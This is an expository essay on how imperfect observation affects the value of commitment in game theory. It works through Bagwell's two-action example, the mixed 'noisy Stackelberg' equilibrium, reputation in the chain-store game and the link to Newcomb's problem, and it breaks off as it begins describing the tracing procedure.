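# The value of commitment when others observe it imperfectly

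## Commitment, first movers and Newcomb's problem

In game theory, a commitment is an action or plan that a party cannot take back. A party that commits first can often gain, because others who see the commitment have to adapt to it. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, trace the idea to Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 studied a market in which two firms choose how much to produce. If one firm (the leader) fixes a large output before its rival (the follower) decides, the rival does best to produce less. Economists call the leader's gain the first-mover advantage.

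This reasoning assumes that the follower sees exactly what the leader did, but often the follower has only a report, a rumour or a measurement. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, argued that even slight noise in the observation eliminates the first-mover advantage, and other economists soon disputed the claim. The dispute also bears on Newcomb's problem, a philosophical puzzle about an agent who chooses after someone has predicted the choice. One common account of the puzzle rests on the value of committing early, and the predictor, like the follower, is an observer who may be wrong.

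### What a commitment needs

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, described commitment as a voluntary sacrifice of freedom of choice that the bargainer cannot undo. In his example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay $16,000. Simply refusing to pay more achieves little if the seller knows that the buyer would. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if the buyer pays more than $16,000 for the house. Any higher price would now cost the buyer more than $21,000 in total, so the buyer would rather lose the house than pay it. A seller who prefers $16,000 to keeping the house will then sell at that price, unless the seller refuses out of spite.

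Huck and Müller take two necessary conditions from Schelling's work. The commitment must be irreversible, and the other side must learn of it reliably. Both can fail in the house example. Schelling noted that the seller might look for the third party, offer a modest sum for releasing the buyer from the bet, and threaten to sell at $16,000 otherwise. The third party wins nothing if the house sells for $16,000, so even a small payment would be worth accepting. The bet therefore binds the buyer only to the extent that the third party is hard to reach.

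If the second condition fails, the buyer can end up worse off than with no commitment. Suppose the seller never hears of the bet and holds out for $19,000. The buyer would otherwise have paid that and come out $1,000 ahead, but now has to walk away because of the bet. Schelling gave a related case in which two parties bargain by letter, and each offer becomes binding when its author signs it but stays unknown to the other party until it arrives. Both may sign before either has read the other's letter, and if the two offers conflict there is no sale.

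Schelling also remarked that neither party may be entirely clear how strong a commitment is, but he did not try to quantify this doubt. Bagwell quantified the part that comes from communication. He assumed that the leader's action is final but that the follower receives a report of it that may be wrong.

### A game with two actions each

Bagwell's own example is small enough to solve by hand. The leader and the follower each choose between two actions, S (for Stackelberg) and C (for Antoine Augustin Cournot, who in the nineteenth century analysed firms that choose their outputs independently). In *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, Turocy (2016) works through the example with Gambit, a program for computing the equilibria of games, using the payoffs below, with the leader's first in each cell.

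| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leader plays S | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Leader plays C | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

The leader gets 1 more from playing C than from playing S, whatever the follower does. It also gets 2 more when the follower plays S rather than C, whatever it plays itself. The follower does best by matching the leader. If the leader plays S, the follower gets 2 from S and 1 from C. If the leader plays C, the follower gets 3 from S and 4 from C.

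Suppose first that the two players move simultaneously or, equivalently, that the follower sees nothing before it moves. The leader's choice then cannot influence the follower's. For the leader, C strictly dominates the other action, meaning that it gives a higher payoff whatever the follower does (6 rather than 5, or 4 rather than 3). A follower who understands this expects C and chooses C as well. The outcome is CC, and each player gets 4.

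CC is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, the solution concept that John Nash proposed in 1951 and that most of this literature uses. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player could do better by changing only its own strategy. At CC, either player would get 3 instead of 4 by switching. At each of the other three cells, at least one player gains by switching. At SS, for instance, the leader can move to C and get 6 instead of 5.

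When the leader moves first and the follower sees the move without error, the follower has four strategies instead of two, because a strategy is now a complete plan that specifies a response to each move the follower might see.

| Follower's plan | If the leader plays S | If the leader plays C |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Play S whatever it sees | 5, 2 | 6, 3 |
| Match what it sees | 5, 2 | 4, 4 |
| Play C whatever it sees | 3, 1 | 4, 4 |
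| Do the opposite of what it sees | 3, 1 | 6, 3 |

If the follower matches, the leader chooses between 5 and 4, so it plays S. This is a Nash equilibrium because the leader has no better action against that plan and the follower has no better answer to S. The outcome is SS, the Stackelberg outcome, and the leader gets 5. The value of commitment is the leader's payoff with observation minus its payoff in the simultaneous-move game, so here it is 5 − 4 = 1. The follower gets 2 instead of 4, so it would have been better off if it could not see the leader's move and the leader knew that.

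But there is a second equilibrium, in which both play C. If the follower plans to play C whatever it sees, the leader does best to play C, and then the follower has no reason to change. The leader again gets 4, even though the follower observes its move perfectly. This equilibrium depends on the follower's plan to answer S with C, which would give the follower 1, while answering with S would give it 2. Because the leader never plays S in this equilibrium, the plan doesn't reduce the follower's payoff, so the definition of Nash equilibrium does not exclude it.

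Game theorists usually exclude it by also requiring subgame perfection. A subgame starts at any point in the game where the players can see everything that has happened so far, and a subgame-perfect equilibrium is a set of strategies that is a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those that play never reaches. Once the leader has played S in full view, the follower's only best reply is S. Playing C regardless is therefore not optimal in that subgame, and matching is the only plan that is optimal in every subgame. Huck and Müller studied a version of the game with somewhat different payoffs and also found two equilibria in pure strategies, of which only the Stackelberg one is subgame perfect.

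So far each player has used a pure strategy, picking one action or plan for certain. A mixed strategy picks among them with set probabilities. Suppose the follower answers S with S, but answers C by playing S half the time and C half the time. The leader then expects 5 from C (half of 6 plus half of 4), the same as it gets from S, so it is willing to randomise too. In any mixed equilibrium, a player who randomises must be indifferent between the actions it mixes, since otherwise it would take the one it preferred. In the simultaneous-move game the leader is never indifferent, because C is always worth 1 more than S, so mixing would lower its expected payoff.

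Let μ be the probability the follower assigns to the leader having played S. The follower's expected payoff is 2μ + 3(1 − μ) = 3 − μ from playing S and μ + 4(1 − μ) = 4 − 3μ from playing C. The follower is therefore indifferent at μ = 1/2, and should play S if μ is higher and C if it is lower.

If observation is perfect, μ is 0 or 1 and nothing needs calculating. Turocy models imperfect observation by a signal, s or c, which reports the leader's action correctly with a fixed probability. Write ε for the error rate, the probability that the signal reports the wrong action. A follower who receives s has to combine it with what it believed beforehand, and Bayes' rule is the formula for doing so. If the follower's prior probability for S was μ, then after the signal s it becomes

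μ(1 − ε) / [μ(1 − ε) + (1 − μ)ε].

The numerator is the probability that the leader played S and the signal was right. The denominator adds the probability that the leader played C and the signal was wrong, which is the other way s can occur.

With an error rate of 10% and a prior of one half, the signal s raises the probability of S to 0.9, and the follower should play S. With the same error rate but a prior of only 5%, the formula gives 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.095), or about 0.32. The signal has raised the probability of S more than sixfold, but the follower should still play C. The effect of a commitment observed through a noisy signal therefore depends on the follower's prior as well as the signal's accuracy.

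### Newcomb's problem and the commitment explanation

The physicist William Newcomb devised Newcomb's problem, and Nozick (1969) brought it into philosophy in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A predictor with an excellent record has already forecast the choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. The agent knows these rules and the predictor's record.

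| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nozick added that if the predictor foresees that the agent will base the choice on a random event, it leaves the opaque box empty.

There is a good argument for each choice. Taking both boxes dominates because the contents of the opaque box are already fixed, and the two boxes together always contain $1,000 more than the opaque box alone. But people who take only the opaque box nearly always leave with $1 million, while people who take both nearly always leave with $1,000. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, one-boxers average $900,000 and two-boxers $101,000. One-boxers do better on average whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%.

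The arguments correspond to two theories of rational choice. Evidential decision theorists judge an act by how good the outcome is likely to be given that the agent performs it, so they count the strong correlation between one-boxing and the million as a reason to one-box. Causal decision theorists consider only what the act can bring about, and they take both boxes because the act cannot change a past prediction. When critics object that they end up poorer, they commonly reply that the problem rewards irrationality, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* notes.

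In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz reports that few of the one-boxers among the undergraduates he taught reasoned evidentially. Most argued instead that a commitment to one-boxing would make it likely that the million is in the box. Many accepted that this argument also supports one-boxing when both boxes are transparent. Evidential decision theorists take both boxes in that case, because an agent who can see the contents learns nothing more about them from its own choice.

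This idea is about as old as the public debate. In 1974 Gardner devoted his *Scientific American* column, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, to Nozick's comments on readers' letters. Of the first 148 readers who tried to resolve the paradox, 89 favoured one box and 37 favoured two. One of them, Robert Heppe, called the situation "isomorphic with one in which the human moves first and openly". Nozick answered that anyone who claims such an equivalence has to explain why the original case is so much less clear than the supposedly equivalent one. Other readers said that their choice would depend on timing. If the predictor acted only after they had begun to think about the problem, they would try to settle on one box, and some of these hoped to change their minds at the last minute and take both. Nozick thought that they underestimated the predictor. They had not committed themselves by Schelling's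 first condition, since they meant to keep the choice open.

These readers lacked the stronger ability, which philosophers call binding. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, defines it as the ability to commit oneself irrevocably to a future plan of action, and distinguishes two ways of understanding it. On the first, the agent has an extra act available now that leads directly to the result of following the plan. On the second, it has the willpower to carry out later whatever it has planned. Schwarz has the first in mind. He describes an agent that binds itself to one-boxing as turning its future self into an automaton, which makes no decision when the boxes arrive.

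On the commitment explanation, an agent takes one box because it committed to doing so earlier. An agent that cares only about what its acts cause has no reason to take just one box once the predictor has filled it or left it empty. Before the prediction, however, the same agent may have good reason to bind itself to one-boxing, because a predictor who can detect the binding will put the million in the box. The value of the commitment is what the agent gains by binding itself in this way.

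Schwarz regards it as uncontroversial that an agent should bind itself if it can and knows in advance what is coming. Causal decision theorists can accept this and still hold that two-boxing is the rational act for anyone who arrives at the boxes unbound. The explanation works only if the agent can bind itself before the forecast is made. Meacham imagines a predictor who makes the forecast before the agent is born. The agent cannot influence that forecast by binding itself, so a causal decision theorist will take both boxes and leave with $1,000, even if it is able to bind itself.

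The payoffs in Newcomb's problem have the same order as the leader's payoffs in Bagwell's game if S stands for one-boxing, C for two-boxing, and the follower's action for the prediction. From best to worst, the leader gets 6, 5, 4 and 3, and the agent in the corresponding cells gets $1,001,000, $1,000,000, $1,000 and nothing.

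## The case that a small error destroys the value of commitment

Bagwell's claim that slight noise eliminates the first-mover advantage rests on a theorem about games between one leader and one follower. The theorem assumes that every signal is possible after every action by the leader (full support) and that the follower has exactly one best reply to each of those actions. Under these conditions, even if the follower's signal is right 99.9% of the time, the game with error has exactly the same pure-strategy equilibrium outcomes as the simultaneous-move game, in which the follower sees nothing.

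### The proof

Let f(y | a) be the probability of signal y when the leader plays a, and let v(a, b) be the follower's payoff when the leader plays a and the follower replies with b. Suppose there is a pure equilibrium in which the leader plays a\* and the follower uses a plan r, which gives a reply r(y) to each signal y. The follower's expected payoff is the sum, over all signals, of

f(y | a\*) × v(a\*, r(y)).

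By full support, every term in this sum has a positive weight. If the reply to even one signal were worse against a\* than some other reply, the follower could raise the total by changing that reply alone. So in equilibrium the follower must give a best reply to a\* after every signal. By the second condition, a\* has only one best reply, b\*, so the follower plays b\* whatever signal it sees.

The same step follows from the follower's beliefs. In a pure equilibrium, the follower correctly expects a\* before any signal arrives, so its prior for a\* is 1. Bayes' rule leaves that prior unchanged after any signal that a\* could have produced. If such a signal points to another action, the follower, whose prior for that action is 0, concludes that the signal is wrong.

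If the leader switched from a\* to another action, the probabilities of the signals would change, but the follower would still play b\*. The leader therefore stays at a\* only if a\* is a best reply to b\*. Since b\* is also a best reply to a\*, the two actions form a Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous-move game.

Conversely, every pure equilibrium of the simultaneous-move game carries over to the game with error if the follower plans to play its equilibrium action after every signal. The leader cannot gain by deviating, because the follower's reply is constant. The follower cannot gain by varying its reply, because it expects the leader's equilibrium action whatever the signal. The first half of the proof shows that the game with error has no other pure equilibria.

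The proof does not depend on the size of the error, so error rates of 40% and one in a million give the same pure equilibria.

### The example with a 1% error rate

In Bagwell's two-action game, the follower has four plans. The expected payoffs with a 1% error rate are below, with the leader's listed first.

| Follower's plan | If the leader plays S | If the leader plays C |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Play S whatever the signal | 5, 2 | 6, 3 |
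| Match the signal | 4.98, 1.99 | 4.02, 3.99 |
| Play C whatever the signal | 3, 1 | 4, 4 |
| Do the opposite of the signal | 3.02, 1.01 | 5.98, 3.01 |

The leader has a reason to play S only if the follower plans to match, in which case the leader expects 4.98 from S and 4.02 from C. If the leader could rely on the follower to match, the error would barely reduce the leader's payoff.

But a follower who is certain of S does slightly better by ignoring the signal. One time in a hundred, the signal is c although the leader played S, and a follower who matches the signal plays C and gets 1 instead of 2. Matching therefore averages 1.99, while always playing S gets 2. Once the follower always plays S, the leader does better by switching to C, getting 6 rather than 5. A follower who expects C then plays C whatever the signal, getting 4 rather than 3. The process stops there, because the leader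 would get 3 instead of 4 by returning to S.

The outcome CC passes the same test. If the leader plays C, the follower sees the signal s one time in a hundred and treats it as an error. Acting on the signal would reduce the follower's expected payoff from 4 to 3.99.

So the error reduces the leader's payoff from 5 to 4 and the value of commitment from 1 to 0. The follower's payoff rises from 2 to 4, but that gain is specific to this example. Kim's *Proposing New Equilibrium Concepts in Dynamic Games with Noisy Signals* applies the argument to two firms that sell similar products and compete on price. Each firm sells α − βp + γq units when it charges p and its rival charges q, and production costs nothing. Firm 1 sets its price first, and firm 2 sees that price plus a normally distributed error, so firm 2 could see any number whatever price firm 1 sets.

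Take α = 12 and β = γ = 1. If firm 2 saw the price exactly, firm 1 would charge 18, firm 2 would respond with 15, and they would earn 162 and 225. With the error, if firm 2 expects 18, it charges 15 whatever report it receives. Firm 1 could then raise its profit to about 182 by cutting its price to 13.50. The only pure equilibrium is the simultaneous-move one, in which both firms charge 12 and earn 144. In this example both firms lose from the error, and firm 2, which observes the price imperfectly, loses more.

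### What the proof assumes

The argument uses full support to show that the follower gives the same reply to every signal. If the signal c could never occur after S, a follower who expected S could plan to answer c with C without lowering its expected payoff, since it would never have to carry out the plan. A leader who switched to C would then usually produce the signal c and get the worse reply. Commitment keeps its value in that case, so the result depends largely on whether some signals can prove that the leader did not act as promised.

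The same step also requires the follower's best reply to be unique, a condition that Huck and Müller state in a footnote. If one number in the example changes so that the follower gets 2 from either answer to S, the follower loses nothing by matching when it expects S, and the leader still prefers 4.98 to 4.02. The leader then plays S in a pure equilibrium of the game with error, although it would never do so in the simultaneous-move game. Such ties are exceptional, and a small change in the follower's payoffs removes them.

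The restriction to pure strategies matters much more, because it gives the follower a prior of exactly 1 on the leader's action. If the leader randomises, the follower is unsure of the action and may find the signal useful. Bagwell knew this and worked out the mixed equilibria of his example, but he stated his conclusion for the pure ones. Van Damme and Hurkens object in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1997) that the conclusion depends on this choice.

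The proof also assumes that the follower knows the leader's payoffs, and that the leader chooses the action that maximises them and carries it out. Without these assumptions, the follower could be unsure of the leader's action even in a pure equilibrium. Finally, the signal must not enter either player's payoff directly. If it did, the follower might want to reply differently to different signals even when it was certain of the action, and the leader could again influence the reply.

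Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, found that pure subgame-perfect equilibria may not survive arbitrarily small noise in games with several players either. But they also found that, outside a set of exceptional payoffs, at least one subgame-perfect outcome of the game without noise is close to an equilibrium outcome of the game with a little noise.

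### Why a tiny error differs from none

Even an error rate of one in a million substantially changes the game's pure-strategy equilibria, and the payoff table shows why. If observation is perfect and the leader plays S, the follower gets exactly 2 whether it matches the move it observes or always plays S. The Stackelberg outcome needs the follower to match, and the tie allows it to. With an error rate of ε, matching gives the follower only 2 − ε, while always playing S still gives 2. The follower therefore prefers always playing S for any positive ε, so the Stackelberg outcome is no longer a pure-strategy equilibrium.

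Bagwell's result requires a follower who optimises exactly. As the error rate falls, the follower gains less by ignoring the signal, but the leader's gain from responding to this does not shrink. At an error rate of one in a million, the follower gains a millionth of a unit by always playing S, and the leader then gains a full unit by switching to C. A follower who disregarded so small a gain would keep matching the signal, and the commitment would keep nearly all its value.

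Subgame perfection, which excludes CC under perfect observation, cannot restore the Stackelberg outcome either. When the signal can be wrong, the follower never knows for certain which action the leader took, so no subgame starts at the follower's decision. As Kim points out, the follower's threat to play C whatever it observes then becomes credible. A follower who expects the leader to play C and receives the signal s believes that the signal is wrong, so its best reply is C.

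In Kim's example, a worker chooses an effort level, and output equals that effort with probability 0.9999 and falls one unit short with probability 0.0001. If the manager expects a certain effort and sees output one unit below it, then in a pure equilibrium the manager must conclude that the worker made the expected effort and was unlucky. Kim finds this belief hard to accept and thinks it more reasonable to conclude that the worker made less effort.

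He proposes a weaker rule, under which the follower must keep its original belief only if the signal's probability, given the expected action, exceeded some small threshold. After a less likely signal, the follower may believe anything. If the threshold is above the error rate, a follower who expects S may take the signal c as evidence of C, and the Stackelberg outcome is an equilibrium again. But CC also remains an equilibrium, so the leader's advantage is possible under the rule but not guaranteed. If the threshold is below the error rate, the advantage disappears again in the example. In games with more actions, the rule can also allow many outcomes between the simultaneous-move and Stackelberg outcomes.

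The likelihood of the signal is also not enough to judge a belief, because an improbable signal is evidence for another action only if that action had some chance of occurring. Kim's manager seems unreasonable because real workers sometimes slack, and a sensible manager allows for that. But such a manager does not start with a prior of 1, so the example is outside the theorem. It is a reason to doubt that the theorem describes many real observers, but it does not show an error in the proof.

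Suppose the follower in Bagwell's example has some doubt that the leader will play S, and gives C a prior probability of d. After receiving the signal c, it still does best to play S as long as d is no larger than the error rate. With a doubt of 0.1% and an error rate of 1%, the probability of S after the signal c is about 0.91, so the follower plays S anyway. If the error rate is only 0.01%, the same doubt leaves S with a probability of about 0.09, and the follower plays C. A sufficiently accurate signal therefore influences the follower for any fixed amount of doubt. Bagwell's argument holds the doubt at zero while the error shrinks, which is why accuracy never helps the leader. The main replies to him each introduce some doubt, either because the leader randomises or because the follower is unsure what kind of leader it faces.

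### Reputation and the chain store

But uncertainty about the leader does not always restore the value of commitment. *Reputation and Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (Adolph and Wolfstetter, 1996) extends Bagwell's argument to a game in which the observers do not know whether the other party can commit.

They started from the chain-store game, which Reinhard Selten introduced in 1978. A monopolist operates in a series of markets, and in each one a different firm decides whether to enter. If the firm enters, the monopolist can accommodate it by sharing the market, or fight it, for instance by cutting prices. The payoffs in each market are below, with b between 0 and 1 and the monopoly profit m greater than 1.

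| | Entrant | Monopolist |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entrant stays out | 0 | m |
| Entrant enters, monopolist accommodates | b | 0 |
| Entrant enters, monopolist fights | b − 1 | −1 |

Selten showed that if everyone is rational and knows the payoffs, every firm enters and the monopolist never fights. In the last market there are no later entrants to deter, so the monopolist accommodates and the last firm enters. In the market before that, fighting would lower the monopolist's payoff by 1 and could not influence the last firm, so the monopolist accommodates there too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier market, back to the first. This conflicts with the intuition that the monopolist should fight early entrants to deter later ones, and Selten called the conflict the chain-store paradox.

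Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, resolved the chain-store paradox by assuming a small probability that the monopolist is strong, meaning that it does better by fighting an entrant than by accommodating one. An ordinary monopolist then has a reason to fight early on, because accommodating even once would reveal that it is not strong. Suppose b is 1/2 and the firms initially believe there is a 10% chance that the monopolist is strong. In the equilibrium that Kreps and Wilson describe, a firm with n markets left, counting its own, stays out if it believes that chance is above (1/2)ⁿ. This threshold is 6.25% with four markets left and 12.5% with three, so no firm enters until the last three markets, however long the series is.

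This does not explain why a monopolist would be strong. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts suggested in 1982 that a strong monopolist might have committed itself to fighting, for instance by building extra capacity or giving its managers contracts that reward aggression. Adolph and Wolfstetter asked whether a rational monopolist would choose such a commitment if the other firms observed it with error.

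In their model the monopolist is tough with probability p and weak otherwise. Both types have the ordinary payoffs in the table. The tough monopolist can bind itself at the start to any complete plan, which specifies whether to fight or accommodate in each market. The weak monopolist only announces a plan and then does what suits it in each market. All the firms see a signal of the plan, which is correct with probability 1 − ε, and every possible plan has some chance of appearing as the signal. A firm that enters expects a payoff of b minus the probability of a fight. The probability p is below b, so the initial chance of meeting a tough monopolist is too low to deter entry.

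Two lemmas describe what the firms can learn from the signal. The action-plan lemma applies Bagwell's step in a new setting. In equilibrium the tough monopolist adopts one plan with certainty, and that plan could have produced any signal, so the firms hold the same belief about the tough monopolist's plan whatever signal they receive.

The type-inference lemma shows that the signal also doesn't help firms tell a tough monopolist from a weak one. Suppose the tough monopolist's plan includes some fighting, and the weak one announces a different plan. If p is 10%, b is 1/2 and the error rate is 1%, then a signal that matches the tough monopolist's plan raises the probability of toughness to at least 92%, while a signal that matches the weak one's plan lowers it to about 0.1% or less. The weak monopolist would do better to announce the tough one's plan, because this could keep firms out of the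 markets where that plan prescribes a fight, without the monopolist ever having to fight. The announcement itself doesn't reduce its payoff. So both types announce the same plan, and the probability of toughness stays at p after every signal. Unlike Bagwell's theorem, this lemma requires a small error. With these numbers, the proof requires an error rate below 10%, because a less accurate signal might not be worth manipulating.

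Since the signal now conveys nothing, the firms are in the same position as if they saw no signal. Adolph and Wolfstetter show that the tough monopolist's plan then cannot include any fighting. If it did, there would be a last market in which the monopolist would fight.

- In all later markets both types accommodate, so the firms there enter whatever has happened before. A weak monopolist therefore has no reputation left to protect in this market, and would accommodate an entrant.
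- The tough monopolist's plan to fight here makes sense only if it keeps the firm out. If the firm might enter anyway, the tough monopolist would have done better to choose a plan that accommodates it.
- So the firm must stay out for certain, provided that the monopolist has acted according to the plan so far. But that gives a weak monopolist a reason to follow the plan in all earlier markets.
- Because both types have acted alike, the firm has learned nothing and still expects a fight only with probability p. Since p is below b, it enters, which contradicts the previous step.

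The only equilibrium outcome is therefore Selten's, in which every firm enters and the monopolist never fights. Equilibrium here means sequential equilibrium, which requires each player to act optimally at every point, given beliefs that follow Bayes' rule wherever it applies. Like Kreps and Wilson, Adolph and Wolfstetter assume that a monopolist recognised as weak can never recover its reputation.

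The same 10% chance that deterred nearly every firm in Kreps and Wilson's model now deters none. Their strong monopolist prefers fighting to accommodating, so the firms can count on it to fight. Adolph and Wolfstetter's tough monopolist dislikes fighting as much as the weak one does, and commits to it only to deter entry. Because the firms' beliefs about its plan do not respond to the signal, it can drop a fight from the plan without losing any deterrence, and it does so wherever a firm might enter. Adolph and Wolfstetter note that if it had to commit to fighting everywhere, the game would be the same as Kreps and Wilson's. Doubt about whether the monopolist can commit is therefore not enough to make commitment valuable. The firms must also have some doubt about which plan a tough monopolist would choose, or know that it has to fight.

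Adolph and Wolfstetter acknowledge as a limitation that they do not allow the monopolist to commit to a random plan. Bagwell's game has a mixed equilibrium that preserves the value of commitment, and they accept that theirs may have something similar. They defend their result by arguing that their equilibrium is strict, meaning that any player who deviated alone would lose by it, which is never true of a mixed equilibrium. The usual methods for choosing among equilibria favour strict ones. They mention Van Damme and Hurkens's method, which selects the mixed equilibrium in Bagwell's model, but call it "unusual" for selecting a weak equilibrium over a strict one.

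This defence works better for Bagwell's example than for the chain store. With a 1% error rate, CC is strict, because the leader would lose 1 by deviating and the follower would lose at least 0.01. In the chain-store equilibrium, the firms enter regardless of which plan the weak monopolist announces. The monopolist is therefore indifferent between all its announcements, so the equilibrium is not strict in the full sense.

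## The reply that the value survives in mixed strategies

Bagwell's theorem restricts both players to pure strategies, so in equilibrium the follower is already certain what the leader did and ignores the signal. In *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, van Damme and Hurkens dropped this restriction and showed that Bagwell's game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the Stackelberg outcome when the error is small. They called it the noisy Stackelberg equilibrium. Under certain regularity conditions, other games between one leader and one follower also have such an equilibrium, and its outcome approaches the Stackelberg outcome as the error rate goes to zero.

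Bagwell himself found the mixed equilibria of his example, so the two sides agree on the mathematics but disagree about whether those equilibria count. Huck and Müller quote van Damme and Hurkens as writing that "the restriction to pure strategy equilibria is not compelling". Game theorists can't avoid mixed strategies altogether. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. Whatever pair of pure strategies they choose, the loser would rather switch, so the only equilibrium is mixed. A survey by van Damme (2002), *Strategic equilibrium*, cites Dresher's calculation that if the payoffs of a large game are drawn at random, the chance of a pure equilibrium is about 63% (1 − 1/e), so more than a third of such games have none.

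Bagwell's game has a pure equilibrium, though, so someone who prefers pure strategies can still apply that preference here. Whether the preference is reasonable depends on what the mixed equilibria look like.

### Deriving the mixed equilibria

Let x be the probability that the follower plays S after the signal s, and y the probability that it plays S after the signal c. The leader's expected payoffs are then

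from S: 3 + 2[(1 − ε)x + εy]

from C: 4 + 2[εx + (1 − ε)y].

The leader will randomise only if the two are equal, which requires

x − y = 1/(2 − 4ε).

Playing S lowers the leader's payoff by 1, but raises it by 2 whenever it makes the follower play S instead of C. To keep the leader indifferent, the follower therefore has to respond to the signal, but only about half as strongly as if it always matched the signal. If it always matched, x − y would be 1, and the leader would strictly prefer S when the observation error is small.

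The follower will randomise after a signal only if the probability of S given that signal is exactly one half. This can't be true of both signals, because s always makes S more likely than c does. So there are two possibilities.

In the noisy Stackelberg equilibrium, the follower randomises after c. The leader plays S with probability 1 − ε, so by Bayes' rule the probability that the leader played S is one half after c and well above one half after s. The follower therefore plays S for certain after s, which gives x = 1. The leader must be indifferent between the two actions, so the follower plays S after c with probability y = (1 − 4ε)/(2 − 4ε).

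In the other mixed equilibrium, the follower randomises after s. The leader plays S with probability only ε, so the probability that the leader played S, given s, is one half. After c the follower always plays C, so y = 0 and x = 1/(2 − 4ε). Huck and Müller call this the noisy Cournot equilibrium because its outcome approaches CC as the error goes to zero.

With CC itself, that makes three equilibria for any error rate between 0 and 25%.

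| Error rate and equilibrium | Leader plays S | Follower plays S after s | Follower plays S after c | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1%, noisy Stackelberg | 0.99 | 1 | 0.49 | 4.99 | 2.01 |
| 1%, noisy Cournot | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0 | 4.01 | 3.97 |
| 1%, CC | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 10%, noisy Stackelberg | 0.90 | 1 | 0.375 | 4.875 | 2.10 |
| 10%, noisy Cournot | 0.10 | 0.625 | 0 | 4.125 | 3.70 |
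| 10%, CC | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

In the noisy Stackelberg equilibrium, the value of commitment is 1 − ε/(1 − 2ε), where ε is the error rate. It is 0.99 with a 1% error rate and 0.875 with a 10% error rate. Under Bagwell's conclusion, it would be 0 in both cases.

The value survives only up to an error rate of 25%. If the follower matches the signal, the leader expects 5 − 2ε from S and 4 + 2ε from C, so C is better above that rate. No plan makes the follower's reply depend more on the leader's action than matching does, so no plan could induce the leader to play S at higher error rates. Turocy found the same limit numerically by using Gambit to solve the game at each level of accuracy. The value of commitment in this equilibrium falls gradually from 1 to 0.5 as the error rate rises to 25%, and then drops to 0.

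The same formulas hold for some other payoffs. Huck and Müller obtain them for their laboratory game, as do Oechssler and Schlag (1997) in *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example*. In all three games, the leader loses half as much by playing S instead of C as it gains when the follower plays S instead of C, and the follower is indifferent when the leader is equally likely to play S or C. With other ratios, the numbers in the formulas would change.

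### Why the leader must sometimes deviate

If the game is played 10,000 times with a 1% error rate and the leader always plays S, the follower receives the signal c about 100 times, always by mistake, and is right to ignore it. In the noisy Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader plays C about 100 times. The signal c then appears about 198 times, 99 times by mistake after S and 99 times correctly after C. A follower who receives it knows that the leader is equally likely to have played S or C, so it can answer with C about half the time without lowering its expected payoff. The leader is willing to play S because the follower sometimes punishes C in this way.

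The follower therefore has reason to heed the signal only because the leader sometimes deviates, and the leader has to deviate at the right frequency. If the leader played C in 200 of the games, about two thirds of the c signals would be correct, and the follower would answer each of them with C. The leader would then expect 4.98 from S and 4.02 from C, so it would stop deviating. If the leader played C in only 50 games, about two thirds of the c signals would be mistakes. The follower would then play S regardless of the signal, and the leader could get 6 by playing C.

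The leader loses nothing by deviating to C. The follower then plays S a little less than half the time, so the leader gets 6 or 4 and averages 4.99, exactly what it expects from S. The follower expects 2.01 whether it uses its equilibrium plan or ignores the signal and always plays S, so in this equilibrium the signal is worth nothing to the follower, although it is worth almost a full unit to the leader.

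As the error rate shrinks, the leader deviates less often, but the follower's answer to c approaches an even mixture of S and C rather than C alone. The outcome therefore converges to the Stackelberg outcome, while the follower's plan converges to that of the mixed equilibrium under perfect observation. Someone who accepts the Stackelberg outcome only because it is subgame perfect gets the same outcome here, but supported by a different and weaker threat.

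The noisy Cournot equilibrium is a tipping point. If the leader plays S slightly more often than ε, the signal s is more likely right than wrong, so the follower answers it with S and the leader strictly prefers S. If the leader plays S slightly less often than ε, the follower ignores s and the leader prefers C. Few people would expect players to stay at this equilibrium, but it shows how little doubt about the leader's action is enough to upset CC. With a 1% error rate, a follower who gives S a prior probability of 2% already answers s with S.

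### Choosing among the equilibria

Having three equilibria makes it hard to predict what rational players will do. Nash justified his solution partly by arguing that a rational prediction should be unique and that players who know the prediction should have no reason to depart from it. As van Damme observes, this argument makes sense only if the theory picks one equilibrium in each game, a task game theorists call equilibrium selection.

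The leader prefers the noisy Stackelberg equilibrium, with a payoff of 4.99 instead of 4, but the follower prefers CC, with 4 instead of 2.01. Since neither equilibrium is better for both players, van Damme and Hurkens had to use another criterion. They combined parts of John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's 1988 theory of equilibrium selection with parts of Harsanyi's 1995 theory, which relied only on comparisons of risk. The resulting theory selects the noisy Stackelberg equilibrium.

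The main device in Harsanyi and Selten's theory is the tracing procedure, which models how players might reason from uncertainty to an equilibrium. Each player starts with a guess about the other's strategy and finds the best reply to it. The players then gradually give less weight to their guesses and more to what the other would currently do, adjusting their replies until the guesses have no weight. To compare two equilibria, the theory derives the guesses by assuming that players know one of the two is the solution but not which, and that every probability of its being the first is equally likely. The equilibrium where the process ends is said to risk-dominate the other.

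Applied to the noisy Stackelberg equilibrium and CC with a 1% error rate, the procedure runs as follows.

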